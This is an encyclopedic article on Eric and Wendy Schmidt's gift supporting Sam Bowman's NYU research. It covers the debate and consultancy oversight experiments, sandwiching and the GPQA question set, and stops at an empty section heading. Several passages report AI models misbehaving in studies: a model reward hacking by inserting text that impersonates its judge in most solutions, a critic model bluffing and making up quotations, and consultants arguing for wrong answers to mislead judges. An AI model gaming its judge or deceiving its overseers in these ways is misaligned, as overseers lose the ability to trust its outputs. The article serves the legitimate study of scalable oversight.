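# Eric and Wendy Schmidt's gift to Sam Bowman's alignment research at New York University

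## The gift and what is on record about it

Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave money to New York University (NYU) to fund research by Sam Bowman, a professor there who works on language models, the AI systems that read and produce text. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt has led the family's philanthropy. Part of the work that mentions the gift is on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. It includes experiments on debate as a way to check an AI system's answers, and a set of very hard science questions called GPQA.

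Almost everything public about the gift comes from one sentence in the acknowledgements of papers and datasets. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) has the sentence in what became its usual form, saying that the project benefited from "financial support to SB by Eric and Wendy Schmidt" and that this support was "made by recommendation of the Schmidt Futures program". The sentence gives neither an amount nor a purpose.

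"SB" is Bowman, so the money supported his research rather than a named project. The same paragraph gives a project title for Samsung Research's money, *Improving Deep Learning using Latent Structure*, and two grant numbers for money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research. It gives neither for the Schmidts' money. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on debate, lists each author's contributions and credits Bowman alone with the funding.

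The sentence identifies the Schmidts themselves as the donors and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative of theirs, only as having recommended the gift. This wording is boilerplate. An astronomy white paper, *From Data to Software to Science with the Rubin Observatory LSST* (2022), thanks the couple in nearly identical words, and *Bayesian Imaging for Radio Interferometry with Score-Based Priors* (2023), on making images from radio telescope data, has a close variant. The phrase probably reflects how the couple organized their giving to science, and it is not evidence that anyone at Schmidt Futures picked Bowman for work on alignment.

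### Bowman, the two NYU groups and Schmidt Futures

In 2016 Bowman finished a PhD at Stanford on early neural network models for text. NYU then hired Bowman as an assistant professor in computational linguistics, a post shared between the linguistics department and the Center for Data Science. NYU later promoted Bowman to associate professor with tenure. Since the summer of 2022 Bowman has been on leave from NYU and has worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic.

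Two NYU groups recur in the acknowledgements. ML² (Machine Learning for Language) develops and studies machine learning methods for processing human language. Bowman is one of several professors who lead it. The Alignment Research Group (ARG) is newer and works on AI safety. Bowman started it in 2022, about three years after the first papers that thank the Schmidts, and led it until 2024.

The couple created Schmidt Futures in 2017. A press release from the Schmidt Ocean Institute, another of their organizations, describes the purpose of Schmidt Futures as finding exceptional people and helping them do more for others. A 2022 Schmidt Futures fact sheet lists a program that gives social entrepreneurs time to develop new ideas, and Rise, which finds talented people aged 15 to 17 and supports them for life. Supporting one professor's research without tying the money to a project fits this approach.

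### Scalable oversight, sandwiching and debate

Three terms from alignment research come up throughout the work that the gift supported.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems reliably when they know or can do more than their supervisors. Companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael and colleagues argue that when people cannot, training rewards answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

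Sandwiching is an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021. If an AI system surpasses every human at a task, nobody can check whether a method of supervising it has worked. Cotra therefore proposed testing such methods on a task that the model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group supervises the model and tries to get correct answers out of it without expert help. The experts then check the result. If the supervisors come close to the experts' answers, that is some evidence that the method works, and researchers can hope that it will still work when no human is better than the model.

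One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so a debater trained to win should learn not to make claims that its opponent can refute. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If a debater can win by confusing the judge, or by making an argument too complicated for anyone to work through, training will reward that instead.

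The NYU experiments combined the two ideas. Michael and colleagues describe theirs as a variant of sandwiching in which human debaters stand in for a powerful AI system. The debaters had read a long story that the judge had not.

### The papers that name the gift

Most of the work that names the gift is not about alignment. The earliest mentions are in two papers from May 2019 about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced eight language-understanding tasks on which the best models tested scored nearly 20 points below people on average. Nikita Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) estimated how well people do on GLUE, the benchmark that SuperGLUE was meant to replace. Both papers thank the couple for "a donation to NYU". Later papers dropped this wording, which is the only indication of who formally received the money.

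Slightly older papers help date the start of the gift. Shikha Bordia and Bowman's *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, from April 2019, acknowledges support to Bowman only from Samsung Research. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018) doesn't mention the Schmidts either, but this is weaker evidence because part of that work took place at a summer workshop with its own sponsors. The gift had probably reached NYU by the spring of 2019. This date is approximate because authors often revise a paper after first posting it and may add a funder then.

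The next few years brought more language research:

- *BLiMP* (2019) tested models' grasp of English grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "the cats eat" and "the cats eats". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, the largest with 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, all scored about 84%.
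- *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) asked when it helps to train a model on one task before training it on another. Its authors tried 110 pairs of tasks. Tasks that call for complex reasoning tended to make the best preparation.
- *BBQ* (2021) measured social bias. Its authors wrote questions about short texts that do not contain the answer, so that the right response is "unknown". When models answered anyway, their answers matched a social stereotype more than half the time, and for one model 77% of the time.
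- *SQuALITY* (2022) is a collection of summaries of long documents, which its authors hired writers to produce.

The sentence does not appear in a paper on overseeing AI systems until April 2022, in the single-turn debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues. The last mentions are from 2023. One is in the debate paper by Michael and colleagues, who ran pilots in the fall of 2022 and collected their data between February and August 2023. The other is in the NYU archive's record for the *GPQA* dataset (Rein and Bowman, 2023), dated November of that year. The table compares these works.

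| Work | Date | Subject | Names the gift? | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* | December 2018 | Training methods for language models | No | Workshop sponsors, Google, NVIDIA |
| *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* | April 2019 | Gender bias | No | Samsung Research |
| *SuperGLUE* | May 2019 | Language-understanding benchmark | Yes | Samsung, DeepMind, NVIDIA, NSF fellowship |
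| *Human vs. Muppet* | May 2019 | Human scores on a benchmark | Yes | Samsung Research, NVIDIA |
| *BLiMP* | December 2019 | English grammar | Yes | NSF, Samsung Research, Intuit, NVIDIA |
| *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* | May 2020 | Training methods for language models | Yes | Samsung Research, Intuit, NVIDIA |
| *BBQ* | October 2021 | Social bias | Yes | Samsung Research, NSF |
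| Parrish and colleagues | April 2022 | Debate | Yes | Samsung Research, Apple, NSF |
| *SQuALITY* | May 2022 | Summaries of long documents | Yes | Apple, NSF, Google Cloud, NYU computing center |
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | Debate | Yes | Open Philanthropy, NSF, OpenAI |
| Rein and Bowman | November 2023 | Science questions for oversight experiments | Yes | Open Philanthropy, NSF, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, NYU computing center |

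The list is incomplete, but it shows how the research shifted. Nine of these works name the gift, and three of the nine, all from 2022 or later, are about overseeing AI systems. *BBQ* is about a harm that models can cause, and the other five are ordinary language research. The research supported by the gift changed with Bowman's interests, as one would expect when money is given to a person.

The other supporters named alongside the gift also changed. Samsung is named in every paper from 2019 to 2021 that mentions the gift, and in one more from April 2022. By 2023, Samsung and Apple are no longer named, and Open Philanthropy, which at the time had a program on the risks of advanced AI, is named instead. OpenAI provided free use of its models for the debate experiments. The NSF is named through most of the period.

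### Amount, date and legal donor

Neither NYU nor the Schmidts appear to have published the size of the gift, the date they agreed to it, or the legal entity that paid it. The acknowledgements don't indicate the size either. *BLiMP* thanks the Schmidts in the same sentence as NVIDIA, which contributed a single graphics card.

Other gifts from the same source were more public. Princeton University's news release *DataX effort jumpstarts demonstration data science project at Princeton* (March 2019) describes a "major gift from Schmidt Futures" to spread data science and AI across the campus. It came out about two months before the first NYU papers acknowledging the couple. A press office may be more likely to announce a fund for a whole university than support for one assistant professor. Bowman's NYU web page lists new funding from the NSF, Google and Open Philanthropy but not the Schmidts,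 though the omission means little because the page is a short list of news from later years.

It is unclear who the legal donor was. The Schmidts give through several organizations, including the Schmidt Family Foundation, so "a donation to NYU from Eric and Wendy Schmidt" could describe a grant from one of these or a payment from the couple's own money. US private foundations must list their grants in their annual tax returns, so the foundations' returns for 2018 and 2019 are the most likely place to find a figure, though they would not show a payment the couple made personally. It is also unclear whether there was one payment or several. The phrase in the 2019 papers is "a donation", but the later phrase, "financial support", could also cover a renewal.

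Open Philanthropy, one of the co-funders, has published a recommendation of $40,000 over three years for a project that Bowman led. It recommended the grant through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers with money and services. The project was to build a dataset and accompanying methods for research on aligning language models. GPQA fits that description, and its record includes thanks to both organizations, but the grant page does not mention it. The figure gives an idea of the size of a small project grant in this field, but does not indicate how much the Schmidts gave.

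### The Schmidts' other giving to AI research

The couple went on to fund a good deal more AI research. Nothing on record ties the gift to Bowman to these later programs.

In 2022 Schmidt Futures launched AI2050, which pays researchers at various stages of their careers to work on hard problems in AI. It described the program as the latest of several efforts by the couple to support AI research. An earlier one, from October 2021, was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness as AI spreads. The *Schmidt Futures* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, puts AI2050 at $125 million. The entry at first called it a program for AI safety researchers. An editor changed this to AI researchers in general after a commenter estimated that "very roughly 40%" of the money was for AI ethics and AI safety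 combined, which would be about $50 million.

The individual awards were smaller. In November 2022 Schmidt Futures (2022) named the first 15 early career fellows of AI2050, at ten universities and a national laboratory, and promised them up to $4 million in total, or at most about $267,000 each on average. This is the closest figure to a standard amount for the Schmidts' support of a single young AI researcher, although the terms of Bowman's gift may have been quite different.

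Eric Schmidt co-chairs AI2050, which now belongs to Schmidt Sciences, an organization the couple founded later. Schmidt Sciences has announced another $12 million for a later group of fellows. In 2025 it opened an AI safety program, and it is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute leads.

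## The NYU experiments on debate

Bowman and colleagues at NYU ran three experiments on debate, publishing two in 2022 and one in 2023. Each tested whether people answer hard questions more accurately with help from experts, some of whom argue for a wrong answer. In the 2022 experiments, reading arguments for both sides made no measurable difference. In the 2023 experiment, judges were right more often with two opposing debaters than with a single expert who might be defending the wrong answer.

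### QuALITY and the gap in knowledge

All three experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (2021), a reading test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, about 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them old science fiction stories. Freelance writers wrote the questions after reading each text in full.

Readers with no time limit then confirmed that each question had one clear answer. Five other people had 40 seconds per question to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. If most of these hurried readers got a question wrong, it went into a "hard" subset and its writer earned a bonus. About half the questions qualified. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the hard questions to new readers with unlimited time, the majority answer was right 89.1% of the time.

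This makes QuALITY useful for research on oversight. People who have read the story can usually answer the question, but others can't guess the answer from general knowledge or find it quickly. Researchers can widen this gap by showing the judge less of the story, and they can grade the judge because they know the right answer. The sandwiching experiment at Anthropic also used QuALITY.

### The 2022 experiments

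For the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues cut each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and defend one option per question, the right one about half the time. Writers could use up to 500 characters of argument and one to three short excerpts from the story. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so a writer defending the wrong answer had a reason to mislead. The published dataset contains 2,944 of these arguments.

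The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds with the story and worked under three conditions at different times:

- the story alone
- the story, plus the excerpts that the writers had picked for each answer
- the story, the excerpts and the arguments

Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took the judge to its place in the story, which probably explains much of the excerpts' value. In a follow-up survey, judges who reported reading the excerpts had been significantly more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy, and a quarter of the judges distrusted them.

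One possible reason for this failure is that the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human passengers. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that wanting captives in good condition is typical of bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that the masters want to study the passengers.

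This time the researchers chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 people from a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, could consult the story and the excerpts, and could abstain. Under the "simple" incentives, abstaining was the better choice for a judge who was less than 60% sure, and the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

The arguments still did not help. Under the simple incentives, judges who saw the opening arguments were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%, while those who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. After the counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and 74.8% without. Under the stricter incentives, judges abstained more, and again the arguments made no significant difference. Poor writing probably doesn't explain these results, since reviewers gave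 a sample of the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average.

### Debate against consultancy in 2023

Michael and colleagues changed the design in several ways. The judge could no longer open the story at all and saw only what the debaters quoted. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team and six members of the research team. A debate went as follows:

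1. The judge read a hard QuALITY question with two possible answers and wrote down a probability for each.
2. Two debaters who had read the story wrote opening statements at the same time, each defending one answer. A statement could have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted real quotations so that the judge could trust them.
3. The judge read both statements, revised the probabilities and could put questions to the debaters. The judge then either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round.
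4. In later rounds the debaters wrote one after the other, but the judge saw neither reply until both were in. Dishonest debaters often took longer, and the delay could have given them away.
5. When the judge stopped, the latest probabilities became the verdict, and everyone learned the right answer.

The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talked to a single expert, the consultant, who defended one answer that was correct half the time. The consultant had twice as much space as each debater, so each round offered as much text as a round of debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, since the consultant tries to mislead the judge half the time.

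#### The judge's score

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally put on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge would score 0 for putting 100% on the right answer, −1 for 50%, and −2 for 25%.

This rule rewards judges for reporting their true confidence. A judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% can expect a score of about −0.88. Reporting 90% instead lowers the expected score to about −1.10, because the added loss when the judge is wrong outweighs the gain when the judge is right.

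The penalty of 0.05 per round was small enough that even a fairly confident judge could benefit from asking more questions. If a judge's probabilities are accurate, the expected score at 90% confidence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.47. At 92% it is about −0.40, a gain of about 0.07, which is more than the penalty for a round. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer. Debaters had no penalty for length because it would have encouraged a losing debater to give up early.

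#### Results

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

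With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points and took fewer rounds. The ten-point difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for which judges took part). Human debate was also the only condition in which judges averaged better than −1, the score they could have got by answering 50% at the start and stopping.

The gap came from dishonest human consultants, who fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. It also debated poorly, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Michael and colleagues interpreted the results as a trend in which debate becomes more reliable, and consultancy less reliable, as experts become more skilled. Two levels of skill are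 thin evidence for a trend, especially as neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from human debate or human consultancy.

The researchers also looked for the causes of each mistake in the human sessions, and a mistake could have several. In consultancy, the most common cause was that the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant (52% of mistakes). In debate, the honest debater had often failed to use important evidence (46%) or the judge had overlooked a clear argument (38%). In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. There were only about 25 mistakes in each condition, so these percentages are rough.

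### Why the 2023 design may have worked, and its limits

Michael and colleagues give three reasons their experiment succeeded where the earlier two had failed. Debaters always had to expect another round, so a false claim was riskier. Judges could ask questions. The gap in knowledge between debaters and judges was also wider. In 2022, judges may have learned enough by skimming the story to pay little attention to the arguments.

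All three changed at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The comparison also changed. In 2022, judges who had good excerpts for both answers but no arguments did as well as judges who had both. The 2023 experiment had no such condition. It showed that two opposing experts are better than one unreliable expert, which is compatible with the 2022 finding that arguments add nothing to well-chosen excerpts.

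The experiment had other limits. The researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023 and the GPT-4 sessions in July, months after the first debates, and the pool of participants changed in between. The experts' only advantage was having read a text, whereas a very capable AI system might also reason or persuade better than its judge. The judges started with no opinion about the stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions on which people already hold strong views.

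The most serious limit is that the dishonest debaters may not have been good enough. A model trained to win over many thousands of debates might find a strategy for winning with a wrong answer that students working part-time for a few months missed. Earlier experiments at OpenAI had found one possible strategy, which is to make a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. Michael and colleagues did not see much of this, but their questions were easier to settle with a quotation.

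### Training models to debate

Two members of the 2023 team soon began training models to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael again used QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. The paper also names the Schmidt gift.

The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and taught it the debate format with transcripts that included the NYU debates. The model then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. A version of GPT-4 trained on human verdicts judged each finished debate by giving its confidence in each side. Training then made the model more likely to write speeches that led to higher confidence in their side, without ever rewarding it for being right.

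Judges were nonetheless about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. Training consultants the same way produced no such gain. Debaters also quoted nearly twice as much from the story after training, while consultants appeared to quote less.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested how much of debate's advantage comes from the two sides answering each other. Judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with debate. They were right 75% of the time when they saw side-by-side speeches from two consultants who had not read each other's. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing a case for both answers. Refutation seemed to add little, although it is central to the original argument for debate.

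This finding also bears on the 2023 experiment, because a single consultant is a weak baseline for comparison with debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how judges can go wrong, describes an experiment in which stronger AI consultants made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often. Forcing a consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time shows what could happen with a deceptive system, but it exaggerates debate's advantage over a system that usually tries to be right.

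### Results from 2026

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a fairer comparison and hid nothing from the judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the strong model defended the solution it had chosen. In debate, a critic also examined the solution and was free to agree with it.

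Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and did not improve it for the other two. The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs that did not benefit, judges checked less once there was a critic. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16–31% in debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update that added mathematics problems, describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

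They also found that a single critique was as useful as a longer exchange, much as Arnesen and colleagues had. Both results concern how well a judge evaluates a finished debate, but the original proposal was to use debate to train models.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge and source of reward. Such training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn higher rewards from the judge without getting better at the task. Without a critic, the model was inserting text impersonating the judge in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose.

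Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% against 72.6%, but accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the true answers produced 77.3% accuracy. The steadiness matters more than the peak, because nobody can tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

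The same experiments also give reasons for caution. In early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to impose a word limit. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and made up quotations, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply in a further round partly offset this, so rebuttals may matter more in training than they do for a finished debate. Kenton and colleagues think debaters trained without such limits will probably hack the judge by default. They also expect sound reasoning to be harder to tell from persuasion on subjects less clear-cut than mathematics.

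The largest recent test with people examined the role of prior beliefs, which the NYU experiment had left open. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 participants to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments.

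Among people who read a debate, the share choosing the correct claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among those who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 50%, so about half of the gain from debate could have come from merely making people doubt their first answer. Accuracy improved more when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, weighted by confidence, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

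AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. When the judges had no beliefs planted in advance, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which was just short of statistically significant, and the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 3 model fell from 72% to 48%. This is a practical problem for debate as a training method, because training needs far more verdicts than people can give and so relies mostly on AI judges.

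## GPQA, a question set for testing oversight

A sandwiching experiment needs questions that experts can answer but other capable people cannot, even with plenty of time and a search engine. If the supervisors can find the answer online, they don't need the model. The QuALITY experiments created a gap in knowledge by limiting the judge's access to a story. Someone checking an AI system's claim about chemistry could look up anything, but would be hindered by a lack of training in chemistry.

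GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", relies on differences in people's training instead of hidden text. David Rein, Bowman and six co-authors released it in November 2023. It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. "Google-proof" means that skilled people from outside the field usually get the questions wrong even with unrestricted web access. Rein and Bowman intended the set for oversight experiments, which they hoped would lead to ways of getting truthful information from AI systems that know more than human experts.

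### How the team built GPQA

The people who wrote and checked the questions had a PhD in one of the three sciences or were working toward one. Each question went through five stages:

1. An expert wrote a difficult question in their own field, with an explanation of the right answer.
2. Another expert in the field tried to answer it and gave feedback.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. A new expert in the field tried to answer the revised version.
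5. Three people with similar training in other fields tried to answer it with unrestricted access to the web. A physicist might get a chemistry question, for example.

Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the dataset cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting Rein's salary. Writers earned bonuses when experts got their question right and when non-experts got it wrong. Non-experts earned a large bonus for a right answer and spent more than half an hour on each question on average, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain their low scores.

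The full collection has 546 questions. The main set of 448 leaves out those that both experts got wrong and those that all three non-experts got right. GPQA Diamond, a stricter selection of 198, contains only questions that at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly. Both experts also had to answer correctly, though the team kept a question if one of them had missed it through a clear mistake.

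### The gap between experts and non-experts

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Skilled non-experts with the web | 34% |
| Best GPT-4 setup tested in 2023 | 39% |
| Experts in the field | 65% |
| Experts, discounting mistakes they later recognized | 74% |

The paper reports two accuracy figures for experts, 65% and 74%, because an expert who disagrees with the official answer may have made a mistake, or the question may be faulty. The team read the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert had acknowledged or described a mistake. Counting those answers as correct adds about 9 points, a quarter of the remaining 35%, and raises the figure from 65% to 74%.

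The gap in knowledge between experts and non-experts is wider than the gap in their scores, because anyone can score about 25% by guessing. A person who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores k + (1 − k)/4, so non-experts at 34% knew about 12% of the answers, and experts at 74% knew about 65%. These are rough estimates, because the question writers chose wrong options that would tempt a non-expert.

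A sandwiching experiment could use these groups as its layers, with non-experts supervising GPT-4. Working alone, the non-experts would score 34%, and by copying GPT-4 they would score 39%. A good method of supervision should raise their score above both figures, and the closer they came to the experts' 74%, the better the method. The weak point in 2023 was the model, because GPT-4 scored only 5 points higher than the non-experts and so could not help them much.

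### An oversight experiment at Google DeepMind

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used GPQA for its intended purpose in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, but with weaker AI models in place of human supervisors. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater or consultant, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

The researchers cut each question to two options and used GPQA for two of the study's nine tasks. In the "closed" version, the judge and the debaters had the same information. In the "extractive" version, the debaters could also read and quote the expert's explanation of the right answer, which the judge could not see. The main results combine tasks of the same type.

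On extractive tasks, all but the weakest judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone. They did better still when they could read the hidden text. On closed tasks, debate again beat consultancy but was little or no better than the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after judging a debate between copies of itself.

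The closed result is discouraging because closed tasks better match the situation GPQA was meant to represent. One possible reason for the result is that the debaters did not know enough. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, reports in *GPQA Diamond* that a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58%, so on many GPQA questions neither debater would have known which side was right.

Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. When the model argued alone, it convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, the judge caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. Catching the errors is probably more important for training.

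### From oversight to measuring capability

GPQA became far better known for testing AI models' capabilities than for testing oversight. It suits this purpose because a computer can grade it, its 198-question Diamond subset is cheap to run, and readers easily understand a comparison with PhDs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched its public hub of model evaluations with two tests, one of which was Diamond. The UK AI Safety Institute included GPQA in Inspect, its evaluation software. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, gave GPQA a score of 11.0 and gave its lowest score, 5.5, to MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

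Scores on Diamond rose quickly:

| Model | Release | Score in Vals AI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95% |

Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on Diamond because the leading scores are close to the maximum. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 96.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent set of results.

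Artificial Analysis compares these scores with 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but those figures are for the full question set. Experts scored 81.3% on Diamond, according to LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, and Diamond's selection rule caps non-expert accuracy at 33%.

Experts new to the Diamond questions would probably score lower than 81.3%, because the team picked these questions partly for the original experts' success on them. Two experts answered each of the 198 questions, so 81.3% means 322 right answers out of 396. The 74 wrong answers must come from 74 different questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, so more than a third of Diamond got in through the allowance for clear mistakes.

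Leading models passed even this figure in the spring of 2025, after only about a year of scoring comfortably between the non-experts and the experts.

### Faulty questions, leakage and small size

Twitter users pointed out a badly worded physics question in GPQA and doubted that the set as a whole could be trusted. The question referred to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, but these operators describe a process that changes a state. It also contained an incorrect formula. One of the experts who checked the question had flagged the wording, but only after the single round of revision was over. A physicist later told Rein that the intended answer was still recognizable.

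Rein replied that there were surely more mistakes. Since experts agreed with the official answer 74% of the time, up to 26% of the full collection could be faulty. Rein had not measured the rate in Diamond but expected it to be much lower, because a faulty question would usually survive there only if an expert had picked the official answer for the wrong reason. In Rein's view, such errors make a test less useful near the top of the scale but don't invalidate lower scores. Near the top, a model's score improves partly because the model gets better at predicting the question writers' mistakes.

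Models may have reached that point. LabIndex cites Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of Diamond, or 16 questions, may be invalid. A model that scores 96.3% misses only about seven questions. If the estimate is right, the best models give the official answer to some invalid questions.

A statistical check found less cause for concern. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses many models' answers to find questions whose official answer may be wrong. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions analyzed, or 3.6%, compared with 4.6% of questions across all the benchmarks covered. On those six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to agree on an answer other than the official one. The statistics cannot show in each case whether the official answer is wrong or the stronger models chose a well-designed wrong option.

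Another possible reason for high scores is that questions leaked into the training data, where a model could memorize the answers. GPQA's creators ask people not to post its questions online for this reason, but some evaluators publish sample questions on public web pages. Leakage is unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores, since models have also come close to the maximum on many other tests of science, mathematics and coding.

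Diamond is also small, with only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. The standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/198), or about 1.4 points at 96%. GPT-6 Astra's one-point lead over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash amounts to two questions, too few to establish which model knows more science.

### Oversight experiments after models passed the experts

Experts score about 81% on Diamond and the best models score 96%, so experts can no longer serve as the upper layer of a sandwiching experiment. If an expert and a leading model disagree about one of these questions, the model is more likely to have the official answer.

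Researchers could still use the official answers to grade non-experts who work with a model. But non-experts who copied a leading model's answers would score about 96%, so a method of supervision could barely improve on blind trust. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the model defend a wrong answer some of the time, as in debate and consultancy. Such an experiment tests whether people can detect deliberate deception, but researchers learn less from it about whether people can catch honest mistakes.

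Another option is to choose harder tasks that a computer can check. When Elasky and colleagues were choosing tasks for their 2026 debate experiments, they found that most benchmarks were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answers. They listed graduate-level science, which GPQA tests, among the things models now do well, and used programming problems and visual puzzles instead.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as "clearly saturated" and recommends, among other replacements, mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check. These problems could also help test oversight, because the program would check the results instead of experts.

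## Bowman's move to Anthropic and the sandwiching experiment there

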